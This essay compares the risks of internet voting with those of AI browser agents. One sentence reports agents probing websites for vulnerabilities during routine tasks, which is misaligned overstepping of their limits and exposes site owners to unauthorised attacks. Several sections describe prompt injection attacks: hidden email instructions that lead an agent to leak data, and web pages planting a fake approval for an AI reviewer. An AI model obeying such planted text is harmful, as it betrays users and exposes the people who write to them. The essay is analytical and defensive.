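OpenAI based its launch decision on judgement rather than a threshold, which has some merit. A single number can't show whether an attack spoils a shopping list or leaks a mailbox, and Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a test can become too easy. But without a stated limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what finding would have delayed the launch.

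Nine weeks later, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan. Releasing a product in stages is sensible because fewer people get hurt if something goes wrong early. But OpenAI staged this release by subscription price and didn't publicly say what it wanted to learn from the first group, so the release wasn't a pilot in the sense used for voting. Two days after the expansion, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advised new users to write some of their own safety rules.

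### Demonstrations

Researchers devised most of the known attacks on released agents. In 2025 Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an unrelated question, it could retrieve that email along with her other documents, follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker. As Cross notes, the victim didn't have to open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it, and said it had affected no customers.

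Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that also began with an email. The researchers first got Anthropic's browser agent to display a harmless pop-up message, then built on that until they could take over the user's accounts on several platforms.

Prompt injection emails now resemble ordinary messages rather than commands to a computer. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 example that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The email mentions in passing that the user's assistant has full authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI concludes that filters that look for malicious text usually miss such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

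In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four exposed the same flaw. One attack corrupted an agent's memory. Another, found by Manifold Security, let any other extension in a user's browser make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The agent started certain tasks in response to a click but didn't check that the click came from a person. If the user had allowed it to act without asking, it would read them without alerting her.

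Manifold's finding is serious, but it is a different kind of problem from EchoLeak. The attacker has to get an extension onto the user's computer, and a proper check on clicks would fix the flaw, which lies in how the agent was built. In both cases, the damage depends on how much the user has connected to the agent.

A demonstration of this kind proves that an attack was possible against a product people were using, but it doesn't show whether anyone else tried it.

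### Malicious text on the open web

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked through the web traffic data it collects to find pages where real attackers had hidden instructions to AI systems. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes 22 techniques the attackers used.

One web page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text stating that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement, presumably to get a scam past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 calls this the first real case of its kind that it knows of, but has no confirmed example of the method working against an advertising checker in use.

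The study sorts attacks into four levels of severity:

- Low: pranks and nuisances, such as telling the model to include a recipe for flan.
- Medium: attempts to influence a judgement, such as getting a recruitment tool to rate a candidate as extremely qualified.
- High: attempts to make money, including unauthorised payments and the promotion of phishing sites.
- Critical: attempts to destroy data or compromise whole systems.

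Unit 42 bases these levels on the attacker's intent because, it explains, defenders can see little of which techniques succeed. A page can therefore be rated critical even if no agent ever visits it, or if every agent that reads it ignores the instruction.

Planted text does harm only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, the software around the model allows the action, and the user approves it when the product asks for approval. A count of malicious pages doesn't measure whether any of this happens. Counting them also takes judgement, because harmless pages contain instructions for AI systems too. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a crude search for hidden or unusual instructions might well flag the article.

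Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, concludes that criminals are "actively" using indirect injection as a weapon. The evidence supports this for attempted attacks. Palo Alto Networks sells products against these attacks, which is a reason to distinguish attempts from successes, but not to dismiss the findings. Unit 42 also notes that the real cases known before its study, such as job applicants hiding "hire me" in a résumé, were mostly minor compared with what researchers had shown to be possible.

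### Confirmed losses

Publicly confirmed damage is much smaller than the demonstrations would suggest. OpenAI writes that attackers most often try to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation, and that the model refuses in most cases the company knows of. In the "rare cases" where the model doesn't refuse, OpenAI relies on the check for outgoing data. It describes no customer who lost money or private data this way, and gives no count of attempts or failures.

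According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. If the figure is right, some companies have lost millions of dollars. But an average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and outsiders can't examine the incidents because IBM bases its yearly estimates of breach costs on interviews with companies it doesn't name.

Agents also do unwanted things when no attacker is involved. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that looked for security holes during routine tasks, but such cases aren't evidence about prompt injection.

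The public record probably misses some attacks. The victim of a data theft may notice nothing, or may see something odd, such as an email she didn't ask the agent to send, and assume the model made a mistake. A firm that traces a leak to its agent may prefer not to disclose it. The agent's developer may know more than the user does, but it has little commercial reason to publish its failures.

Successful attacks may also have been rare. Ordinary phishing still works, so criminals may not need to learn a new method, and until recently few people had connected an agent to anything worth stealing. Dots and the general release of Claude in Chrome have changed that, so even if there were few successful attacks in 2025, that is a poor guide to 2027.

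### What a maker can see and an election office can't

The companies can find out more by keeping records of what their agents read and do. If a user complains that her agent forwarded her mail, an investigator can look for an injected instruction in what the agent had read, then run a copy of the model on the same text to see whether it does the same thing. The investigator can then search other users' records for that text.

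A developer can also measure how much its own checks miss. Before launching Dots, OpenAI took records of its employees' agents at work and edited them so that some action was no longer permitted, for instance by deleting the user's permission. It made 30 such cases for each of six types of harm and counted how many its reviewing model rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked legitimate work. The reviewer did somewhat worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which is the kind of doubt a clever injection tries to create.

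An election office has none of these options when malware changes a vote on a voter's phone. It can see when the voter logged in and that an encrypted ballot arrived. If she complains that her vote was changed, the office has no record to replay, because the ballot is secret. In the formula for a clean record, an agent's maker can raise *d*, the chance of noticing a successful attack, far above what an election office can achieve.

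Monitoring can't raise *d* to 100%, because an injection that fools the model may also fool the program that monitors it. Keeping records also raises privacy problems. To check actions in Chrome, Anthropic's software analyses a screenshot of the user's browser, and the company can keep a copy. Some business customers insist that an AI maker delete their data immediately, which protects their secrets but leaves the maker nothing to search if somebody discovers a new attack a month later. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI is previewing a way to monitor these customers' use for danger without storing their data. This may catch an attack as it happens, but it's less useful against one that nobody recognised at the time.

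Users see much less than makers do, only the finished task, the requests for approval and whatever history the product displays. A hijacked agent may complete the task correctly while also doing something else. Everyone else depends on what the makers publish. An election office couldn't say how many votes malware had changed, even if it disclosed everything it knew. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, could each estimate how many attacks on their agents had succeeded per million tasks, but neither included such a figure when it released its agent more widely.

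## How the risk gets redescribed

An organisation that adopts a system with a known weakness usually has to explain the weakness to the people who will use the system. It can compare the weakness to a more familiar one, give the system a reassuring name, or choose a number that makes the danger look small. A redescribed risk is a known weakness that remains in the system but is presented so that it looks acceptable.

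Redescribing a risk can be honest. Few voters could understand a technical report on server encryption, so someone has to explain it in simpler words. A fair description gives people roughly the right idea of how much harm an attack could do, how likely anyone is to notice it, and who would bear the loss. Suppose a clerk says that only 150 people vote by email, in a city where the closest race had a margin of 2,000 votes. She makes the risk to the result sound small, and it is, because switching all 150 votes would change the margin by only 300. If she says instead that email is as safe as the post, she may be right about a single ballot, but voters won't learn that one attacker could change all 150 at once.

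This test doesn't settle whether a risk is worth taking. It only shows whether people have heard enough to decide.

### The malicious postman

In March 2015 Halderman and Teague showed that an attacker could change votes in iVote, the online voting system in New South Wales. Ian Brightwell, the electoral commission's chief information officer, replied that the attack needed expertise and several preconditions. Barwick's *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system* quotes him as saying that the attack's likelihood was "as real as a malicious postman replacing a postal vote".

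He may have been about right for a single vote, but a postman can reach only the ballots on his round. Halderman and Teague found that an attacker who had broken the outside server's temporary key could use it against any number of voters whose connections they could intercept. Renewing the attack every 12 hours would have cost about $100 each time, or roughly $1,000 for the five days that iVote was exposed. Eldridge notes that iVote's supplier, Scytl, made the same comparison, and adds that even unsophisticated attackers can trick phones into joining a false wifi network and that governments can reroute internet traffic on a large scale.

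Clinton Firth, a security contractor for the commission, argued that the attack would have worked on only one voter at a time, according to iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission answers iVote critics*. That limit does little to reduce the risk, because a program can repeat the attack on thousands of voters.

Scytl later made a better case for the comparison. In 2020 a member of the state parliament raised the critics' objection that each postal vote travels separately while all online votes go through one channel. Campbell (2020) replied in *Scytl response to questions on notice* that postal votes also converge on a central point. He said a postal worker can open an envelope and change the ballot with little chance that the voter will find out, whereas someone who intercepts an encrypted vote can't read it, and the voter can check that it arrived. He reported that nearly half of iVote's users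 had checked their votes in 2019.

Campbell is right that postal voters have no such check, so a single altered ballot may well be harder to detect in the post. But encryption doesn't help against an attack like the one in 2015, which changed the vote before the browser encrypted it. He also considered it an advantage that few people run iVote, because officials can watch them more closely, but this also means an attacker needs to corrupt fewer people. It would have been fairer to compare the 2015 flaw to giving a criminal access to many of the state's sorting offices.

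Brightwell also compared iVote with paper elections and their faults. He told a conference that a security guard had wandered past stacks of blank ballots in the middle of the night, and that officials noticed only because the guard had used a computer there to register for iVote. He also said that three teams counting the same 2,000 ballots would get three different answers. He was right that officials shouldn't judge online voting against an imaginary perfect paper election.

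But counting mistakes are mostly random, while fraud favors one candidate. Suppose counters misread 1% of 280,000 ballots in a close race between two candidates, each time giving the vote to the wrong candidate. The 2,800 mistakes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 100 votes. An attacker who switched 2,800 votes from one candidate to the other would shift it by 5,600.

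Makers of agents compare prompt injection to the tricks criminals play on people. Anthropic compared it to phishing when it announced its browser pilot, and OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering. The comparison correctly conveys that attackers keep changing their methods and that no single update will stop them. In its post, OpenAI also listed what a hijacked agent might do, such as sending money or deleting files, so readers could judge the possible harm.

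The comparison with scams is less accurate about detection. A person who falls for a scam has at least seen the message, and may remember it and be warier next time. A user whose agent obeys hidden text probably never saw the text. The Decoder objected that people can learn to resist social engineering, while it is OpenAI's job to find a technical fix for prompt injection. It argued that by equating the two, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents can be excused for falling for scams because people do. The objection is somewhat harsh, since most of OpenAI's post describes its own work on the model, but The Decoder is right that OpenAI is the one who can fix the problem.

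### A "secure document portal" in Anchorage

Anchorage, Alaska, has let people return ballots electronically in local elections since 2018, when it introduced voting by mail. At first voters could use email or fax. In 2025 the city added a website called the Secure Document Portal, which any registered voter can apply to use. The city checks the voter's details and signature, then emails her a link. She logs in and fills in a ballot on her phone or computer. The portal sends the ballot to the election centre, where staff print it and process it with the others. Of the 147 people who voted electronically that year, 136 used the portal.

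A public dispute over the portal began on 13 November 2025 with a New York Times story headlined "Will People Trust Voting by Phone? Alaska Is Going to Find Out". The story called Anchorage's voting an "experiment" and prominently featured Bradley Tusk, the investor who campaigns for voting by phone. According to Alaska Watchman, a conservative news site, the story also wrongly said that the city would first try the method in 2026.

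The municipal clerk, Jamie Heinz, replied the same evening in the Municipality of Anchorage's *Clerk Issues Statement in Response to New York Times Elections Coverage* (2025). She called the article "an egregious misrepresentation" and said that electronic return was seven years old, that fewer than 200 people a year requested it on average, that nothing would change for 2026, and that voters would receive paper ballots by mail as usual. These corrections were accurate, and someone who read only the headline would have greatly overestimated how many people in Anchorage vote by phone.

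The newspaper stood by its article as accurate and said it drew on interviews with the city's own officials. Heinz later said her staff had thought they were providing anecdotes for a story about many places, since roughly 2,500 other jurisdictions offer something similar. Bodon and Biondini report in *Anchorage election officials push back on 'misleading' claims about its mobile voting* that she then got calls from a municipality in Vermont, a Maryland legislator's aide and foreign media.

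Tusk's organisation had added to the confusion by claiming on its website that Anchorage would be "the first city to offer mobile voting in its municipal elections". The city's portal is actually OmniBallot, made by the company Democracy Live. The day after the article, Tusk's organisation announced its VoteSecure software and said that Democracy Live would use it, but Democracy Live had not used it by the spring of 2026. In March 2026 the city sent Tusk a letter demanding that he stop making false claims, and his organisation amended the page. Even Alaska Watchman, which had caught the newspaper's mistake about the date, reported that Anchorage used Tusk's platform.

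Heinz went too far in calling it "factually inaccurate" to say that a new experiment would let all voters cast ballots from their smartphones. The word "new" was wrong, but any registered voter could already apply, and the portal works on a phone. A voter who fills in a ballot on her phone and sends it through the portal is voting by phone, regardless of what the city calls it. CITP Blog describes similar relabeling by vendors, some of whom claimed that "online voting" is not "internet voting".

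The term "secure document portal" suggests a place to sign a lease, and Bodon and Biondini compare the portal to DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. If someone alters a lease, either party can check it against their own copy. A voter can't check a secret ballot this way, because once staff have separated it from her name, nobody can tell her which ballot is hers.

The city's claim about paper is more misleading than the name. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Voting by Secure Document Portal* says a "voter-verified paper ballot" is available for a hand recount. Election specialists use that phrase for paper that the voter has checked. In Anchorage, the voter checks her ballot on a screen, and staff print the version they receive. If malware on her phone changed Smith to Jones, the printout would say Jones, and a hand recount would count the vote for Jones. CITP Blog, writing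 about Colorado, made the same objection to calling such a printout a paper ballot.

The phrase implies a way to detect altered votes, which a printout that the voter never sees can't provide. The phrase may have been intended to mean only that the voter reviews her choices before sending them.

The small number of votes gave Anchorage a better defence. Ahead of the April 2026 election, 182 people had used the portal, too few to decide anything but a very close race.

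Anthropic called the first version of its browser agent a "research preview". The name serves as a warning that the product is unfinished. Willison, who thought the agent's failure rate was catastrophic, credited the company for devoting most of its announcement to security risks. Keeping the name while selling the agent to everyone would have been misleading, but Anthropic had changed it to "beta" by the time it opened the agent to all Max plan subscribers.

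### Protection for part of the system

Before the 2015 election, officials in New South Wales told the public that an iVote ballot was "fully encrypted and safeguarded, it can't be tampered with". The ballots were encrypted, but that didn't make tampering impossible.

Vendors have made similar claims for blockchain, a shared record designed so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. But as CITP Blog points out, an attacker can change a vote before it enters the blockchain. Large cloud-computing companies do protect the servers they rent out, according to the same blog, but the voting company still has to write the software that runs on those servers, and a bug in it could let an attacker change votes as they arrive.

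Anchorage tells voters that 1,500 independent researchers have tested its portal, but it doesn't report what the researchers were allowed to attack, what they found or what Democracy Live then fixed. Swiss Post, by contrast, let the public attack its system in 2026 and afterwards disclosed the number and severity of the bugs. Those results are more useful to a voter or journalist than a count of testers. Anchorage also says the portal has served nearly 20 million voters in more than 5,000 elections since 2008, but that record does little to rule out undetected fraud.

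Companies that make agents often offer a benchmark percentage as assurance, but that percentage can depend heavily on which test they choose to report. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero on a special set of four attack types, including instructions hidden in a page's invisible form fields or in the title of a browser tab. On the broader test, the rate was still 11.2%. A company that wanted to mislead people could have advertised only the zero. Anthropic published both numbers and gave the worse one as a reason to keep the release small.

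Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for the released product, reports an attack success rate of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and warns that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks may succeed where the tested ones failed. That is a fair use of a percentage, but readers still have to work out the scale themselves. If a million agents each faced one attack like those tested, a success rate of 0.08% would mean 800 hijacked agents. A deleted draft and a leaked mailbox also count as the same kind of failure in this percentage.

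### Leaving the checks to voters and users

New South Wales relied on voters to discover fraud. After the 2015 election, the electoral commission wrote that it would have expected its telephone checking service to alert anyone whose vote had changed. About 1.7% of iVote's users, some 4,800 people, tried the service, and the commission said none of them had found anything wrong.

This later turned out to be false, according to Juvonen's blog post *If it weren't for those meddling cryptographers!* (2019), which quotes the commission's response at length. More than a year after the election, it emerged that 10% of attempts to check a vote had retrieved no vote. Mistyped numbers could explain many of these failures. But a message that the system can't find a vote is just the kind of warning the commission was relying on, so it should have investigated before reporting that nothing was wrong.

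People who voted in the last few minutes had no time to check their votes, because the phone service for checking them closed when voting did. Halderman and Teague noted that an attacker could safely change those votes, and could slow the website down near the deadline so that more people voted too late to check.

Anthropic tells users of its browser agent, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". That responsibility covers messages, purchases and any data the agent opens or changes. The company also strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, and sites that contain other people's personal information.

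Following the advice about other people's information would rule out using the agent on almost any mailbox. Yet when Anthropic announced the pilot, it said its own staff had used the agent to manage calendars, draft email replies and handle expense reports. Users who don't follow all the advice are responsible for the result, but following it means giving up much of what the agent is for. By default, the agent now acts without asking when it classes an action as low-risk, so users are responsible for some actions they never saw.

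A company can fairly hold users responsible for choices such as which accounts the agent can open. Using a separate browser profile without banking or health accounts, as Anthropic suggests, would greatly limit what an attacker could reach. But users have no way to examine or improve the model, so the company can't fairly expect them to make up for its failure to recognise a well-disguised instruction.

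### Small groups that grow

New South Wales introduced iVote so that people with impaired vision could vote without telling a helper their choice. The state later opened it to people with other disabilities, people who lived more than 20 kilometres from a polling place, and anyone who simply declared that they would be outside the state on election day.

About 47,000 people used iVote in 2011, according to Government News, and the commission expected 150,000 to 200,000 in 2015. About 283,000 used it that year. *Manageable risk* (Easton, 2015) reports that the commission hadn't foreseen how many people would qualify, and suggests that some may have claimed to be away to avoid the queues. The original reason for accepting the risk was strong, because a blind voter who needs help with a paper ballot gives up her secrecy. But it didn't apply to most of the people who joined later, many of whom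 could have voted early or by post.

Brightwell suggested keeping online voting below 10–15% of all votes, so that officials could compare the online and paper results and notice if they disagreed. Such a comparison might expose crude fraud, but the results could also differ for innocent reasons, since people who are travelling may vote differently from people at home. The limit was also far too high to protect a close race. In 2015 iVote handled only about 5% of the vote, which was still far more than enough to decide the last upper-house seat. According to Eldridge, a parliamentary committee later recommended that the government not expand iVote beyond its existing role.

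Anthropic's browser agent began as a pilot with 1,000 testers and is now available on every paid plan. The company also relaxed some of the agent's limits. It blocked financial sites during the pilot, but the agent can now use them with the user's permission. Anthropic had a better reason to expand than New South Wales did, because it had measured a steep fall in successful attacks. But it had looked for pilot testers whose work wasn't sensitive or safety-critical, and its paying customers now include people who do such work.

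### Accepted risk

By August 2015 Brightwell was speaking openly about iVote's weakness. He told a government technology conference that browsers "will always be vulnerable" and called this "an accepted risk". He also took personal responsibility for the outside server that had exposed the votes, saying including it "probably wasn't a great decision".

Few officials are this candid about their mistakes, but he was speaking five months after the election. Before it, voters had heard that nobody could tamper with their votes. The commission had accepted the risk on behalf of candidates and voters who didn't know it existed. In March Brightwell had said the commission never presented iVote as completely free of risk, which is hard to reconcile with what voters had heard.

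OpenAI has been more open about its browser agent. In December 2025 it conceded that nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely, and it called being "clear-eyed about that tradeoff" part of building responsibly. A subscriber who reads this can keep the agent out of her mailbox, but the people who write to her don't get to make that choice, even though an attack could expose their messages too.

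### When nothing goes wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people come to regard a departure from a rule as normal. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights had succeeded, managers came to treat the damage as tolerable and kept launching.

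In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI companies are repeating this mistake. He thinks developers should treat all language model output as untrusted and have other software check it before it can do harm. Instead, he writes, companies take "temporary" shortcuts under competitive pressure, and when nothing bad happens, the shortcuts become standard practice. He points out that companies now sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. Willison (2025), who quotes the essay at length, had been worrying that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a spectacular economic loss.

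The concept fits best where a run of successes is the main reason for continuing or expanding a system's use. Anchorage argued this way when it cited 5,000 elections, as did the Estonian electoral committee when it claimed that six elections had passed without an incident. Internet voting is in one respect more prone to the problem than the shuttle was, because engineers could recover the boosters and see the damaged seals, while an election office usually has nothing to inspect. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety against an attacker than against a mechanical fault, because an attacker can wait for an election that matters.

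It fits Anthropic less well. The company's move from asking permission to approving many actions automatically looks like the drift Rehberger describes, but it followed tests in which far fewer attacks succeeded. Anthropic also later attacked its November 2025 safeguards with stronger methods and published a much worse result than the one it had originally relied on. Companies that take the absence of incidents as proof of safety don't usually do that.

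The word "deviance" also implies that somebody broke a rule. Anchorage's Assembly, the city's elected council, approved the portal in December 2024 after one of its committees was briefed on it that August. The city acted against the advice of four federal agencies, which it was free to do. Elected bodies often accept risks, and calling every such decision deviance would make the term useless.

Accepting a risk openly is reasonable when the people who decide understand what could go wrong, answer to those who would bear the loss, and have some way to limit the damage or learn of it. For example, a soldier whose paper ballot would arrive too late can sensibly choose a risky electronic ballot over none. It is also sensible to run an agent in a browser profile that contains nothing the user would mind losing. Anchorage could meet the same standard fairly easily by publishing, for each race,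 the number of electronic ballots next to the winner's margin. If the margin is more than twice that number, altered electronic ballots can't have changed the winner. Otherwise, the losing candidate would at least know that the printouts can't settle who won.

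## Why some places refused or withdrew and others carried on

Anchorage's Assembly approved electronic ballot return although four federal agencies advised against it. Other governments heard much the same advice and either never started or stopped after trials. The experts' arguments varied little, so they can't by themselves explain why the decisions differed.

| Place | Decision | What came before | Who decided |
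|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2008 | Stopped | Researchers found flaws in published code | National government |
| Norway, 2014 | Stopped | Two trials and a change of government | National government |
| Finland, 2017 | Never started | A working group's review | National government |
| Estonia, 2017 | Carried on | Researchers found a flaw in the identity cards | National electoral committee |
| Ontario, after 2018 | Most carried on | Voting sites slowed down on election night | Each municipal council |
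| Switzerland, 2019 | Stopped, resumed in 2023 | Researchers found flaws in published code | Federal authorities and Swiss Post |
| New South Wales, 2022 | Stopped | A fault shut voters out | State electoral commissioner |

These cases are few and self-selected. A government that considers internet voting for a month and then drops it rarely publishes a report, so the record overrepresents places that got as far as a trial.

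### Stopping without a disaster

Norway's internet voting trials were popular and produced no known fraud, but the government ended them in June 2014. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Internet voting pilot to be discontinued* (2014) gives political disagreement as the main reason. Without broad political support, the government saw no point in paying for more pilots. The ministry also noted that voters knew little about the system's security mechanisms.

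Press accounts put more weight on security. BBC's *E-voting experiments end in Norway amid security fears* emphasised voters' fears that their votes might become public. VentureBeat's *Norway axes online voting experiment over security threats* reported that outsiders had read the published code and found that the encryption relied on predictable random numbers. It also said the ministry recognised a "broad political desire" for internet voting, the opposite of what the ministry wrote. Science Norway concluded that politicians' trust in the system, not the public's, had decided the matter. Democratic Audit's *Governments should consider the consequences* (2016) points out that a new government stopped the trials. That government probably felt little loyalty to its predecessor's project. The security warnings may have mattered mostly because they gave sceptical parties a good argument.

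Finland's refusal followed the experts' reasoning more closely. A Ministry of Justice working group concluded in December 2017 that the risks outweighed the benefits, largely because the technology could not yet combine a verifiable result with a secret ballot. Finland had also had trouble with polling-place voting machines in a 2008 trial in three municipalities. The machines recorded no vote for 232 people who left before completing the last step, and a court ordered new elections.

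In the Netherlands, citizens abroad could vote online in 2006. That October, a campaign group showed on television that it could reprogram the machines used at most Dutch polling places. In 2008 the government returned to paper ballots, and it cancelled online voting for the regional water boards after researchers found flaws in the code. The Dutch and the Norwegians could stop easily because everyone who lost internet voting still had another way to vote.

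### A lockout in New South Wales

New South Wales kept using its iVote system after the discovery in 2015 that outsiders could change votes. It also kept using it after performance problems in 2019 that may have affected 35,000 to 45,000 people, according to the NSW Electoral Commission's *Technology assisted voting* (2023). For the local elections of December 2021, held during the pandemic, the state let many more people use iVote. The commission expected 218,000 users and got 652,983, and the system shut some of them out.

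On 16 March 2022, the day before a court ruled on the three disputed elections, the commissioner decided not to use iVote at the 2023 state election. iTnews' *NSW dumps iVote system until after 2023 state election* attributes the decision to a lack of confidence in a planned new version. This concerned one product and a deadline, but the commission's later review went further, calling internet voting "a high-risk channel" in a worsening threat environment. The review proposed bringing internet voting back in 2027 only for voters who are blind or have low vision, an estimated 4,000 people, and only if a secure product was available.

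The review also proposed a law to keep an election valid if the new system failed in specified ways. This could avoid an expensive rerun. But one organisation warned that blind voters might conclude officials could disregard their votes.

These voters lost the most when iVote ended. They could still vote by telephone, but they had to tell an operator their choices. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Blind advocates allege NSW's removal of online voting system is a breach* quotes a solicitor who said that iVote had let them vote independently and in secret for the first time. The state government then turned down three funding proposals for the planned return of online voting, according to InnovationAus' *Budget crunch sinks NSW digital voting revival*, and the commission had to delay it.

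### Ontario changes its vendors

Ontario had a larger breakdown in October 2018, with a very different result. *Online Voting in Ontario's Municipal Elections* (Essex, Cardillo and Akinyokun, 2020) traces the breakdown to a bandwidth limit. Dominion had asked a hosting company for a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The company took this as the maximum Dominion might need and set the working limit at a tenth of it, about half of what Dominion expected to need at the peak. From around 6 p.m. on election night, the voting sites of 43 municipalities slowed dramatically and some pages stopped loading.

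Nearly a million people were eligible to vote in those places, many of which had no backup paper ballots. Eight municipalities extended voting that evening, and 35 extended it by a full day. Months earlier, the clerk of Sarnia had told a reporter that he had no disaster plan and would have to ask his vendor about one.

Most of these towns kept internet voting despite its visible failure. Dominion had 49 municipal clients in 2018, including six that escaped the slowdown because they offered online voting only in the advance period. By 2022, according to the census by Klassen and colleagues, eight of the 49 had given up online voting, 34 had changed vendors and seven had stayed with Dominion. Dominion had 23 clients in 2022, so 16 of them must have been municipalities that hadn't used it in 2018. The total number of municipalities using internet voting rose from 177 in 2018 to 219 in 2022.

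Most councils that left Dominion seem to have treated the slowdown as one supplier's failure. That was a sensible view of the slowdown, because a better-run supplier can provide enough bandwidth. But no supplier can protect a vote from malware on the voter's phone, and the slowdown gave councils no reason to consider that risk.

The councils' reasons are mostly unknown. The slowdown may have done more damage than the totals show. About one in six of Dominion's clients gave up online voting, but we can't tell whether that was unusual without the rate among the other vendors' 128 clients. According to Brock University, Nicole Goodman's research found that technical problems like those in 2018 can turn people against online voting. Online voting kept growing in Ontario, whether or not that happened there.

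A council that drops internet voting may later return to it. Huntsville dropped it after a server failure in 2010, but AMO lists the town as voting only by internet and telephone in both 2022 and 2026. AMO's list covers 86 municipalities that had chosen their voting methods for 2026. Fifteen of them had added internet voting since 2022, and none had dropped it. Ten others that already voted online had removed their paper ballots, while three had brought paper back.

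### Who can say no

No single authority in Ontario could have stopped internet voting after the slowdown. Provincial law lets each council approve an "alternative voting method", and Essex and colleagues note that it doesn't contain the word "internet". When the researchers asked the responsible ministry in 2018 which municipalities would vote online, it had no list. A federal parliamentary committee had advised against internet voting on security grounds in 2016, but only for federal elections.

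A vendor that one council turns down can therefore try the next. Niagara Falls stayed with paper and postal voting for 2026. Neighbouring Niagara-on-the-Lake approved online voting by six votes to three, partly because the clerk feared disruption to the mail, according to The Niagara Independent's *Niagara Falls and Niagara-on-the-Lake councils come to divergent conclusions regarding online voting*. Vendors can also make it cheaper for a council to adopt online voting alongside its neighbours. Matthews reports that in Dufferin County, Intelivote based its price on the combined number of voters in seven municipalities, though each signed its own contract.

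Local control also makes refusals possible. Global News' *Online voting 'more inclusive' for residents, Woodstock mayor says* lists Toronto, Ottawa, Windsor and Hamilton among the cities without online voting. Hamilton suffered a cyberattack in 2024, and its council later rejected a staff recommendation to offer online voting, citing security, election integrity and public confidence. Large cities can also pay for independent advice. Toronto commissioned a security assessment of vendors' proposals in 2014. Essex and colleagues write that some small municipalities rely almost entirely on their vendors for such expertise.

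Guelph bought no online voting system because none of its three bidders passed the test it had set in advance. The city asked bidders whether they met Canada's new voluntary standard for online voting and gave technical quality a heavy weight in the scoring. One vendor missed the baseline requirements and the other two fell below the minimum technical score. The voluntary standard became binding in Guelph because the city made it a condition and was willing to buy nothing, but other councils remained free to hire the same companies.

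In the United States, each state legislature decides, and the results are similarly mixed. Rhode Island passed a law allowing electronic return, while supporters of a bill in California withdrew it. Lawsuits on behalf of voters with disabilities in several states mostly ended in a compromise called remote accessible vote by mail, in which voters return their ballots on paper.

Central control doesn't guarantee caution, as Estonia showed in 2017. Researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to vote online. The electoral committee went ahead with online voting in that October's local elections, and the government suspended the affected certificates only in November. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Estonians also use the cards for banking and public services, so distrusting them for voting would have cast doubt on those uses too.

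Money already spent seems to matter less than this kind of dependence. New South Wales withdrew iVote despite contracts that Le Guay's *NSW's iVote no more…for now* puts at $12.9 million, and the Pentagon cancelled SERVE after paying for it. New South Wales could fall back on paper, which most of its voters already used, and its software contract with Scytl was due to expire the next month. To withdraw, an Ontario town without paper ballots would have to find poll workers, counting machines and a new budget, and Estonia would have to move half its voters to another method.

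### Courts on both sides

Germany's Constitutional Court set the strictest legal test in March 2009. About two million Germans had used voting machines without paper records in the 2005 federal election. The court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election and its result without special technical knowledge, and that these machines didn't allow this. The complainants didn't have to prove fraud to win that point, but the court let the 2005 result stand because nothing showed that the machines had miscounted.

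The same principle would be a serious obstacle to internet voting, though the ruling didn't concern it. Mathematical proofs that only a cryptographer can follow would probably fail the German test, even if they were sound. Austria's Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to internet voting in 2011, when it struck down the rules for an online student election.

This test is stricter than the one people apply to medicines and aircraft, which they routinely trust without being able to check. Elections differ because voters may suspect that the people running them want their side to lose, whereas patients have no such reason to distrust a drug company. Germany's courts still accept some loss of transparency in exchange for access, since the country allows postal voting, which the public can't fully observe either.

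Pakistan's Supreme Court gave access much more weight, ruling that technical obstacles could not deny overseas citizens their right to vote. According to *Pakistan's Internet Voting Experiment* (Haq, McDermott and Ali, 2019), the court gave a government agency ten weeks to build an internet voting system, although the agency had asked for four months. A task force then had three weeks to examine the system, and found that it didn't keep votes secret and that an overseas voter could cast votes in constituencies other than her own.

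The experts' report stopped the system's use in the July 2018 general election. A month later, the court found it "safe, reliable and effective" enough for a pilot. In October, 6,146 people used it in by-elections, out of about 632,000 who could have registered. The trial ran smoothly, but the election commission conceded in its report that the system violated ballot secrecy and lacked auditability. Parliament voted in 2021 to extend internet voting to overseas citizens generally, and a new majority limited it to pilots again the next year.

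### How Switzerland came back

Switzerland is the only place in the table that stopped, rewrote its rules and started again. In June 2019, after researchers found the flaws in Swiss Post's systems, the government dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular method. It then consulted Swiss and foreign experts in computer science, cryptography and political science.

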